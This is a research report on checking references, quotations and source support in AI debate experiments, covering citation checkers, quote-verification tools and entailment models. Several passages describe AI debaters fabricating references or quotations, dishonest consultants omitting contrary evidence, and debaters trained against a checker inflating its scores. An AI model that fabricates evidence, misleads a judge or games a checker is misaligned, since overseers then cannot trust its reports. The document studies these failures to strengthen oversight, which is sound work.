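| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 | 120 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.16 |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 | 0.809 | 0.875 | 0.30 |
| CiteAnchor with OpenResearcher-30B | 384 | 128 | 0.822 | 0.750 | 0.16 |

GPTZero flagged almost half of the sound references. CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 54 of them (1.9%) and missed 89 faulty ones. CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash missed only 23 faulty references but flagged 149 sound ones, so it may be the better choice where a person will review every flag.

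Much of CiteAnchor's advantage comes from the order of its decisions. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same search results and asked for a single overall judgment, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.841 to 0.643.

A checker's false-flag rate can vary widely from one set of references to another. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 sound references from manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 in Shi and colleagues' other test set, which paired real references with artificially altered ones. This is most likely because that set's references came from official bibliographic entries, which are cleaner than what people write in manuscripts, though a gap this large may also reflect how the two tests were run.

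Kim and colleagues found a similar spread across checkers, which wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of sound references. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Even with the same prompt and settings, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. They attribute the difference to changes in the service offered under that model name. Whoever runs a debate would therefore have to keep testing the checker on references known to be sound. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

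The searches are cheap. CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $12 for all 3,356 references, or a third of a cent each, including both model calls and paid searches. CiteAudit with the same model cost about $36, mostly because it made 3,204 paid searches to CiteAnchor's 1,039. Time may matter more in a live debate, since Khajavi and colleagues' system takes an average of 8.7 seconds per reference just to find candidate works. Sorting true flags from false ones is a larger burden than searching, and Kim and colleagues think it is what limits the use of these tools.

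### What a flag is worth when few references are fabricated

About 14% of the references in Tong and colleagues' test were faulty, which is far more than in most published papers. If *p* is the share of references that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound references that the checker flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna, *r* is 0.809 and *f* is 54/2,889, or 0.0187. Suppose debaters cite 10,000 references and 1% are fabricated. The checker catches 81 of the 100 fabricated references and flags 185 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 81 of its 266 flags are correct, so precision falls from 0.875 to about 0.30.

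CiteAnchor's recall is probably above 0.809 for wholly invented references, since it correctly handled 92.4% of those that could not be traced to any one real work. But even perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.35 at this base rate, because the false flags come from sound references, which far outnumber the fakes.

If 1% of citations are fabricated, about 70% of flags would fall on sound citations. An honest debater who cites ten real sources would have a 17% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that errors are independent, and a 31% chance with twenty sources. If a flagged citation meant forfeiting the debate, each false flag could give the win to an opponent who may be defending the wrong answer. Debaters would also learn to cite few sources and to prefer famous papers that every index contains, even when a more obscure report is better evidence.

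The case for forfeits is stronger if fabrication is common. With 10% of references fabricated, the checker's precision would be 0.83, and with 30% it would be 0.95. The rate among debaters with a browser is a guess. But a penalty that works will lower the rate, so a growing share of the debaters it punishes will be innocent. A checker with a fixed error rate may therefore be safe to rely on at the start of training and unsafe later. Its recall may also fall, because debaters may learn which kinds of fake get through.

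A more sensible rule would let the debater respond to a flag by correcting the reference or producing the source. If the debater did neither, the judge would disregard the citation. Forfeiture might still be fair for a confirmed fabrication.

### Books, reports and dead links

The error rates above apply mainly to academic papers in English. Of the 423 faulty references that Tong and colleagues examined, 388 were to papers, 31 to web pages, datasets, software and reports, and 4 to books. The physics benchmark of Khajavi and colleagues is even easier, because 85% of its references lead to arXiv. Their system did very well at recognising the benchmark's wholly invented papers (an F1 score of 0.983), but they expect it to be less effective in fields with poorer indexes. In a debate about a low-emission zone, the best evidence might well be a council report or a consultant's traffic survey, which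 may not be in any scholarly index.

Different kinds of source need different rules. CiteAnchor looks for books in Google Books and accepts differences between editions. For web pages, it opens the cited address and doesn't treat a missing author as an error. When Tong and colleagues replaced these rules with one general procedure, the F1 score fell from 0.841 to 0.761. CiteTracer labels every non-academic source "potential", which avoids false accusations but leaves the checking to a person.

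Works in other languages are also harder to match, because an index may spell a Russian or Chinese author's name differently, or list only the original title when the debater has translated it into English. The two titles would then share no words. The debater could help by giving the title in both languages.

Language models have trouble checking very new papers. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of sound references from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which had appeared after its training data ended. Two Claude models with later training data showed no such rise. Searching doesn't fully solve this, because databases also take time to add new papers.

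A program can usually confirm that a paywalled journal article exists, because the title, authors and DOI are usually public, but it can't check a quotation without access to the text. A subscription-only market report may have no public record beyond a sales page.

When a link is dead, CiteAnchor looks for an archived copy of the page. A copy is strong evidence that the source existed, because it shows what was at the address on a particular date, before the debater had any reason to change it. Web archives miss many pages, so the lack of a copy is only weak evidence that the source never existed. A debater can avoid this problem by archiving each web source when citing it.

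The most general remedy is to require the debater to supply the document. This works for an out-of-print book or an unpublished report, and it takes little effort if the debater has read the source. But the document alone doesn't prove that the source is real, because a model that can invent a reference can also write the report. The checker still needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a library catalogue entry or a mention by the organisation that issued the document. If there is none, the checker should leave the reference unresolved.

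### What a working link proves

A working link shows only that something is at the address. The page may hold a different paper, as with the 35 arXiv numbers, or the right paper may be unreviewed, retracted or bad.

A program can also wrongly accept a fake reference when web pages repeat it. One reference in Tong and colleagues' collection names an invented survey on deploying language models. Its arXiv number belongs to a paper on web search, but the reference appears on other web pages. CiteAudit accepted it and cited one of those pages as evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna also accepted it, both from memory and with web search. CiteAnchor rejected it because no bibliographic record had that title, and a page that merely cites a work doesn't show that the work exists.

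Scholarly indexes can also mislead. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a paper that Google Scholar lists as part of ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. The researchers found no such paper by the listed authors at the conference, nor any paper with a similar title. They also found a real paper whose title Semantic Scholar had cut short, so a reference copied from there no longer matched the arXiv record. A program could flag a debater who copied that reference in good faith, even though the work exists.

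Some of these entries arise because Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. If a published paper cites an invented work, that work can get an entry, and the next checker to search for it will find a match. CiteAnchor ignores such entries. This is sensible, but it will sometimes discard the only online trace of a real work that is old or obscure.

A checker can make the problem worse by storing its own verdicts. CiteTracer adds each reference it has verified to its memory, and CiteAudit accepts a new reference without a search if it is similar enough to a stored one. Both shortcuts save money, but a fake that passes once could then pass every time, along with close variants of it. Before an important debate, a judge would do better to have the reference checked again against a first-hand source, such as the work's publisher, a repository that holds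 the text or a library that owns a copy.

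## How have debate experiments verified quotations, and did it help the judge?

Debate experiments have usually checked quotations with a string search of a single supplied text that the judge can't read. Judges were more accurate when debaters could quote the text than when they could only argue. But the search shows only that the words are in the text, and a debater defending a wrong answer can often find accurate quotations that seem to favor it.

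### The quote tool

Following an earlier design by Ansh Radhakrishnan, Khan and colleagues asked debaters to put a pair of tags around every quotation. A program then checks each one:

1. It converts the quotation and the whole story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
2. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
3. It replaces the debater's tags with "verified" tags if it finds a match, and with "unverified" tags if it doesn't.

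The program ignores text in ordinary quotation marks without tags. Khan and colleagues told the model judge to count such text as unverified too, and to trust only verified quotations. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The labels also appear in the transcript that the debaters read before the next round, so an opponent can point out a quotation that failed verification. In the debaters' instructions, the researchers warned of deductions for unverified quotations and encouraged each debater to point out when the other offered no direct quotations.

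### Accuracy with and without a debate

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and used only its science-fiction stories, which run to about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to know them. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator answered correctly with unlimited time and that fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had rated the best distractor.

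Two copies of the same model, GPT-4-Turbo in the main test, argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant had 300 words per argument, so debate and consultancy transcripts both had at most 900 words. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive one.

The table gives the main accuracies, which date from 2024.

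| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy in debates. Judges were more likely to be right when they were more confident. In debates without this questioning, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

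Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection for persuasiveness. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill, so judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate.

These results may depend heavily on the quote tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't read the story couldn't tell.

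### What the quotations contributed

To test how much the tool mattered, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of debate and consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The experts could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. They argue that an expert with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that free text of any kind helps such an expert be persuasive. They kept the combined version for their main experiments because it is more natural for people to read.

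This result is slightly uncomfortable for debate, because if the judge does best without any arguments, the useful part of the exchange is that two opponents each pick passages from the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) similarly think that quote verification accounts for the judge's accuracy on QuALITY more than argument does. They doubt that people supervising much stronger AI systems would have such a tool.

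The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking quotations from the effect of having them, because the arguments-only version removed both. In a second test that comes closer, Khan and colleagues took transcripts for 150 questions and changed only the labels, for instance by marking one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With their first set of instructions, the model judge's accuracy barely changed, which means it gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. They then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the quotations of the debater defending the wrong answer were labelled unverified, and low when those of the debater defending the right answer were.

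So the label didn't help this judge until the instructions explained how to use it. Khan and colleagues report that even with the better instructions, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations. The test also shows that a false flag can do harm, because changing the label turned the judge against an honest debater whose quotations were just as accurate as before.

The tool probably also affected what the debaters wrote. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often invented them. (A quotation counted as invented if it was longer than seven words and had no overlap with the story.) Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations passed the check, and Khan and colleagues think this is one reason it beat Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But a stronger model is better at many things, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that verified quotations helped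 it win.

However, there is a more direct reason to think that checking changed the debaters' output. When a model wrote several versions of an argument, the program labeled the quotations before the stand-in judge chose between them. This put versions with failed quotations at a disadvantage, and debaters whose arguments were selected this way used more verified quotations. Training on the judge's verdicts would presumably have the same effect, provided the judge pays attention to the labels.

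Human judges relied on the quotations too. Of the 16 who filled in a survey, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Human judges in the main test got 161 of their 953 verdicts wrong, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues looked for the causes by reading the transcripts of all 161, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Michael and colleagues did the same for their experiment with human debaters, in which judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

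The table compares the two analyses. An error could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The last two columns represent only about 25 errors each.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | AI debates, 2024 | AI consultancies, 2024 | Human debates, 2023 | Human consultancies, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% | – | 52% |
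| Honest debater or consultant chose evidence poorly | 67% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked evidence or a clear argument | 25% | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent's points | 26% | – | 21% | 0% |
| Correct answer rests on inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

In the AI debates, most of the mistakes began with the honest side's choice of quotations. The honest debater often didn't use a passage from the story that plainly showed the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. It also often repeated a quotation from an earlier round. An honest debater's use of unverified quotations contributed to none of the wrong verdicts in debates and to 3% of those in consultancies.

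Choosing better quotations wouldn't prevent every wrong debate verdict. In 26% of them, the correct answer was difficult to show by quotation at all. A question about a character's attitude, for example, may depend on the tone of a whole scene. This problem could be worse with research papers, where the evidence may be in a graph, or may be that the study lacked a control group and the paper never mentions it.

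In the consultancies, verifying quotations did little to protect judges from omissions. A dishonest consultant could quote accurately from passages that seemed to favor the wrong answer and leave out those that disproved it. Judges tried to get the missing passages by asking questions, but usually failed. They couldn't tell an honest consultant who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding it.

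The human debates had a similar result. Michael and colleagues allowed the same total length of quotation per round in debate and consultancy. Consultants used more, with 402 characters of new quotation per round against 362 for the two debaters together. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate, yet they were less accurate in consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, so the debater needs less quotation to support it.

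Their AI debaters, copies of GPT-4, used the same quote tool poorly. Together they added only 127 characters of new quotation per round, and 35% of what they quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). A quote tool is only useful if the debaters can find the right passages. The models in all of these experiments are old, and current ones should be much better at that.

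### Other texts, and judges who can read them

Conclusions about quotation drawn from a single collection of stories may not apply to other texts. Kenton and colleagues used nearly the same tool on three kinds of text: the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles with yes-or-no questions, and expert explanations of answers to very hard science questions. They renamed the tags from "quote" to "passage" because models asked for quotes often reproduced only characters' dialogue, and found nothing to quote in articles without characters.

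The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of different strengths served as judges. Three of the judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when they answered without the text. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was no more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the text. All four were most accurate when they read the text themselves.

The science questions were probably easier for the honest side than real research would be. The supplied text explained why the correct answer was correct, so the debater defending the wrong answer had to quote from a text that contradicted it. On a contested scientific question, a debater can usually find a paper that supports its side.

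On tasks with no text to quote, such as mathematics and general knowledge, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Khan and colleagues similarly found that debate with GPT-4 as both debater and judge did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten standard benchmarks. This fits the idea that verified quotations account for much of debate's benefit, but doesn't prove it, because the judge in those tasks already had the same information as the debaters and so had less to learn from them.

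In an experiment from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), two models discuss whether another model's answer to a task contains an error, and the judge can read both the task and the answer. The instructions tell the debaters to cooperate in finding the truth rather than to win, and to support their points with quotations from the task. A program checks the quotations by exact match.

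Removing this check made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues report F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, the average over three tasks was 86.20 with the quote system and 86.15 without it. They conclude that each part of their prompt helps, but a difference of 0.05 is well within the noise. In a separate test, the same pair's average had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across random seeds.

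It makes sense that the check adds little here, because the judge can see whether the task contains the quoted words and cooperating debaters have no particular reason to misquote. Chen and colleagues also ran competitive debates, where they found what they call fake evidence, which they describe as debaters misinterpreting the task's requirements. A string search couldn't detect this, since a debater can quote the task exactly and still misinterpret it.

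Judges of debates with real citations fall somewhere between these two cases. Unlike the judges of the QuALITY debates, they could often open the source, but most won't read a 40-page paper to check one line. The quote tool is generally more useful to judges who read less of the source.

### What a string match leaves open

Suppose the study of the low-emission zone contains these three sentences: "We found no evidence that the zone reduced asthma admissions. Nitrogen dioxide showed a 30% reduction over two years. Traffic fell by 3.5%." The table shows how a program following the three steps above would treat some quotations from the study.

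| What the debater puts in tags | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A 30% reduction, over two years" | Verified | Capitals and punctuation don't count |
| "a 30% drop over two years" | Unverified | One word differs, though the meaning is the same |
| "the zone reduced asthma admissions" | Verified | The program doesn't consider the words before the match |
| "Traffic fell by 35%" | Verified | Deleting punctuation turns 3.5 into 35 |
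| "asthma admissions ... a 30% reduction", in one pair of tags | Unverified | The fragments don't form one unbroken string |
| "asthma admissions" and "a 30% reduction", in separate tags | Both verified | Each fragment is in the text |

The third row is the most serious, because the debater has reversed the study's finding without changing a word of the quotation. The last row is nearly as bad, because the debater can join the two fragments with its own words to make a claim the study doesn't. Very short quotations are almost useless as evidence, since a common word will match somewhere in any long text. In a story, a verified quotation may also come from a character who is lying.

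The fourth row shows an easily fixed flaw in the program. Removing the decimal point does little harm in science fiction, but for scientific papers the program should leave numbers unchanged, including their minus signs.

Failures like the one in the second row are harder to avoid. An honest debater who quotes from memory may get a word wrong, and a match that tolerates small differences would accept the quotation. But dropping "not" from a 20-word sentence changes only 5% of it, so a looser match could also accept the changes that matter most. It seems better to keep the strict match and, when it fails, show the judge the closest passage in the source. The judge can then see at once that "drop" and "reduction" mean the same thing.

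Showing more of the source also helps with missing context. If the program displays the whole sentence around each quotation, the judge can see when a debater has left out opening words such as "We found no evidence that". In the interface that Michael and colleagues built, a side panel lists all the quotations in the order they appear in the story, which helps the judge see how they fit together and might expose a debater who has put two distant events side by side. Neither display shows a qualification ten pages later, so the judge still needs the support check to determine whether the source as a whole supports the claim.

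Even the string search becomes less reliable when debaters quote sources from outside a supplied text. The checker first has to obtain the right text. A genuine quotation can then fail the search because a PDF splits words at the ends of lines, a web page has changed since the debater read it, or the debater translated the quotation.

The search can also verify a quotation when it shouldn't. If the program searches all the cited documents at once, it will verify a sentence from one paper that the debater attributes to another, so it has to search only the document named. If the debater supplies the copy of the document, a match proves only that the words are in that copy. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to debates that quote the published literature.

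### Making false quotations impossible

A system can prevent a debater from writing a false quotation, instead of checking the quotation afterwards. GopherCite, a 2022 model by Menick and colleagues, worked this way. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. While GopherCite was writing a quotation, the program ruled out every token that would depart from the source document, so the quotation had to be verbatim. After "a 30% reduction over", for example, the only permitted next word would be "two", because no other word follows that phrase in the study. This method, known as constrained generation, requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which an experimenter may not have when using a company's model over the internet.

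In a simpler method, which works with almost any model, the debater gives only the quotation's location, such as sentences 212 to 214 of the second document, and the program copies those sentences into the transcript. Some commercial interfaces return citations as pointers of this kind into documents the user supplied. If the pointer is wrong, the judge sees a real passage that has nothing to do with the claim, which is fairly easy to notice. Pointing to whole sentences also stops a debater from quoting only the second half of a sentence. The method is close to the pixel rule in Irving and colleagues' image experiment.

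Neither method falsely flags an honest debater over wording. Like a string match, though, they can't detect selective quotation or quotes taken out of context, and they don't stop a debater from misdescribing the source when paraphrasing it.

Tools that prevent misquotation also remove some information, because the judge learns something about how careful or honest a debater is when it is caught misquoting. Training with such a tool won't teach a debater to quote accurately when the tool isn't there. Prevention is probably still better for reaching the right verdict in a single debate, since a misquotation may be an honest slip.

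### What the judge should see

When a quotation fails the check, the program can label it, delete it or impose a penalty. Khan and colleagues used labels. A label keeps the argument readable and lets the judge decide how much the failure matters, but the judge still sees the false quotation, and some model judges accepted it despite the label.

Labels may also affect how judges see unlabeled material. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with news headlines. People who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings at all. A plausible reason is that readers assumed that headlines without warnings had been checked. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

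If judges of debates behave like readers of headlines, a system that marks only failed quotations would make every other statement in the transcript look better than it should. Khan and colleagues marked both verified and failed quotations, which removes the ambiguity for tagged quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted only verbatim quotations, which should also be fairly safe, because the system then gives unmarked sentences no credit. But most of a debater's text is paraphrase and argument that no program has checked, and judges might trust a sentence more because it introduces a verified quotation. None of the four debate experiments tested this. A label such as "these words are in the source" would be more accurate than "verified", and less likely to suggest that somebody has checked the claim.

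Deleting quotations that fail verification prevents the judge from believing them. But honest debaters who make small errors also lose their evidence, and their remaining argument may no longer make sense.

Penalizing debaters for false statements is even riskier. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters also make mistakes, and asked judges only to decide which answer was correct. The judges still usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes led them to choose the wrong answer. In 8% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

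As with flagged references, the debater could correct a failed quotation before the judge disregards it. The program would show the closest passage alongside the label, and delete the quotation if the debater hadn't corrected it by the next round. With a model judge, withholding the quotation until the debater corrects it might be safer, because telling the judge to disregard false words doesn't always work.

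## How does one check that a real source supports the claim?

A debater can quote a source word for word and still claim more than the source shows. To catch this, a checker has to find the passages that bear on the claim, read them in context and decide whether they are enough to support it. Language models are fairly good at this. But even trained people disagree on about one case in ten, and much more often on difficult ones, so a judge should see both the verdict and the passage it is based on.

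### Grades of support

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" if it passes the "According to this source" test. Annotators applying the test may not fill gaps with their own assumptions, and they must reject a statement that is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a small detail.

Most automatic checkers rely on textual entailment. A text entails a statement if someone who reads the text would conclude that the statement is true. Entailment models usually assign one of three labels: the text entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither.

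A debate needs four grades for how well a source supports a claim. Support is full if the source supports the whole claim, and partial if it supports some of the claim and leaves the rest open. The source is inconclusive if it doesn't settle the claim either way, and contradicts the claim if it gives evidence against it.

Few checkers report all four outcomes separately. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), annotators chose between full, partial and no support. Onweller and colleagues' evaluator gives a zero whether the source contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) also groups claims the source doesn't address with claims it contradicts, because contradictions were rare in its data.

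Merging these two cases hides a difference that a judge would want to know about. A source that doesn't address the claim doesn't support it, though the claim may still be true, whereas a debater who cites a source that contradicts the claim has supplied evidence for the other side.

### Truth and reliance

Support is different from truth, since a retracted paper can fully support a false claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* deliberately leaves source quality to other tests.

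Support is also different from reliance, which is whether the model used the source to reach its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. A model may write from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any retrieved page that supports this. The citation is correct but doesn't show where the answer came from. Systems that look for sources only after writing an answer produce unfaithful citations by design.

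Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents without any factual context, and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

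This suggests that the model often reaches an answer first and then looks for words that match it. The researchers tested only one model, which is now old, and had to assume that the added phrase didn't change how the model reached its answer. The rates may be quite different for other systems.

Whether a source supports the claim matters more to a judge than whether the debater relied on it to reach its answer. A debater with an assigned answer has its conclusion before it reads anything, so it will always look for sources that fit. That is acceptable as long as the sources support the claims, but it would be a mistake to treat the citations as an explanation of why the model believes its answer.

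Adding citations after an answer is written can also weaken their support for it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, these answers scored almost as well for correctness as answers written with the passages in view (38.3 against 40.4). But the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT wrote with the passages in view. The answers from memory were often right but didn't resemble any passage the search had found.

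### From an argument to a verdict

Suppose the debater who wants to keep the low-emission zone writes: "Nitrogen dioxide fell by 30% over two years because of the zone. It also cut childhood asthma admissions by 30%, with the biggest gains in poorer districts." The only citation, to the cohort study, follows the second sentence.

The checker first has to decide what the citation covers. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because language models often cite that way. In a debate it would be safer to require a citation for each claim. Otherwise the debater can say later that the source was never meant to support an earlier sentence.

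Next, the checker splits the argument into single claims and restores any missing context. For example, "it" becomes "the zone", and "the biggest gains" becomes a statement about asthma admissions. The annotators for *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* had to decide whether a statement was clear before they could see the source, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in what the statement left out. Unclear statements are common. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 benchmarks for support checkers and discarded about 42% of them because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation."

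The third step is to find the relevant passages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to list every span of text that supports a sentence, including redundant and partial support. A program checks whether each span appears verbatim in the text, and another model call checks whether the spans together support the whole sentence. If either check fails, the model tries again. After too many failures, the sentence counts as unevaluated.

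In a debate, the checker should also search for passages that go against the claim. A list of supporting passages would include the 30% reduction but leave out the researchers' statement that they found no evidence of an effect on asthma.

The last step is to compare each claim with the passages and grade it. The table assumes that the study had no comparison city and gave no figures by district.

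| Claim, with context restored | Relevant part of the study | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide fell by 30% over two years | "Nitrogen dioxide showed a 30% reduction over two years" | Full |
| The zone caused this fall | The fall itself, with no comparison city | Silent |
| The researchers found that the zone cut childhood asthma admissions by 30% | "We found no evidence that the zone reduced asthma admissions" | Contradicted |
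| Asthma admissions fell most in poorer districts | None | Silent |

If the checker had treated the debater's first sentence as one claim, the grade would have been partial. A partial grade is often a sign that the claim needs splitting further.

The grade in the third row depends on how the checker words the claim. If the claim is about what the researchers found, it is false. If it is about the city, the grade depends on how precise the study was. A study that ruled out a fall of more than 5% contradicts the claim of a 30% fall, but a study too small to rule out a 30% fall neither supports nor contradicts it. The sentence about finding no evidence fits both cases, so the checker needs the range of uncertainty around the estimate, which is probably in a table.

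Splitting claims doesn't necessarily make a checker more accurate. Tang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Splitting each sentence into two to four facts raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered their own best checker's score by 1.4, while making checking two to four times as expensive. Restoring context didn't change GPT-4's score.

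However, Tang and colleagues' test asked for only one verdict per sentence, and a judge needs to know which part failed. They recommend splitting sentences to locate errors, and think restoring context still matters when the checker has to search for the right document.

### Scoring a whole argument

Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that gives a piece of writing two scores for its citations. Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the set of passages it cites, and φ(*P*, *s*) the verdict of an entailment model, which is 1 if the text *P* entails *s* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

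recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model reads all the cited passages together, so two sources can jointly support a sentence that neither supports alone. For precision, a citation *c* is irrelevant if

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

In other words, it doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other citations are enough without it. Then

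precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

The recall of the whole text is the average over its sentences, and the precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose a debater writes three sentences with four citations. Source A is the cohort study, which also reports that traffic fell by 3.5%. Source B is the council's traffic count, and source C is the council's page about the charges.

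| Sentence | Recall | Citation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide and traffic both fell. | 1 | A | 1 |
| | | B | 0 |
| The zone charges the most polluting vehicles. | 1 | C | 1 |
| Childhood asthma admissions fell by 30%. | 0 | A | 0 |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. Source B scores 0 because it covers only traffic, and source A supports the whole first sentence without it. That is a little harsh, since B confirms half the sentence. Gao and colleagues' human annotators gave credit for partial support, and under their rule precision would be 3/4. If A had covered only nitrogen dioxide, the sentence would have needed both sources, and both would have scored 1.

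These averages are useful for comparing systems but can mislead a judge. The sentence about asthma matters most to the debate, yet its failure lowers the recall score by only a third. Adding seven trivial sentences with good citations would raise recall from 0.67 to 0.9. Wallat and colleagues point out a similar problem with citations that support only words already in the question. A judge should therefore get a grade for each claim and ignore the average.

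Selecting text by its score also makes the score less reliable. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall, as scored by the entailment model. On one dataset, the model put the recall of the selected answers at 83.9%, while people put it at 79.3%. Without this selection, the two figures were almost the same (75.3% and 74.7%). Training a debater against the checker selects for high scores much more strongly than choosing the best of four answers, so the gap in a trained debater could be much larger.

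### Small checkers and large models

Checking whether sources support an argument can take many model calls, because one argument may contain dozens of facts. Researchers have therefore trained small models to do it. The best model from Tang and colleagues had 770 million parameters and was trained partly on synthetic examples in which a claim follows only if the reader combines two sentences. Its balanced accuracy on ten human-labeled datasets was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running about 13,000 tests cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

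The average includes some poor results. On one of the ten datasets, which uses questions written by experts in various fields, both models scored about 59%, when guessing would score 50%. Debates are most useful on questions like these.

Seo and colleagues compared a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with large models from 2024 and early 2025. They gave the large models nine worked examples, which improved almost every model's performance. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, multiplied by 100. ClearCheck is a small checker that the researchers trained themselves.

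| Checker | News, dialogue and general text | Scientific claims | Tables and other complex formats | Several reasoning steps | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples | 81.0 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 84.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

(The last column isn't an average of the others, presumably because the researchers calculated it over all the examples together.)

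MiniCheck nearly matched the large models on straightforward text but fell well behind on tables and on claims that take several steps to verify. ClearCheck closed part of this gap after training on claims built from chains of facts in different Wikipedia articles. It might make sense for a debate to use a small checker for simple claims and a large model for the rest. Current large models are probably better than o1 at checking claims, and much cheaper.

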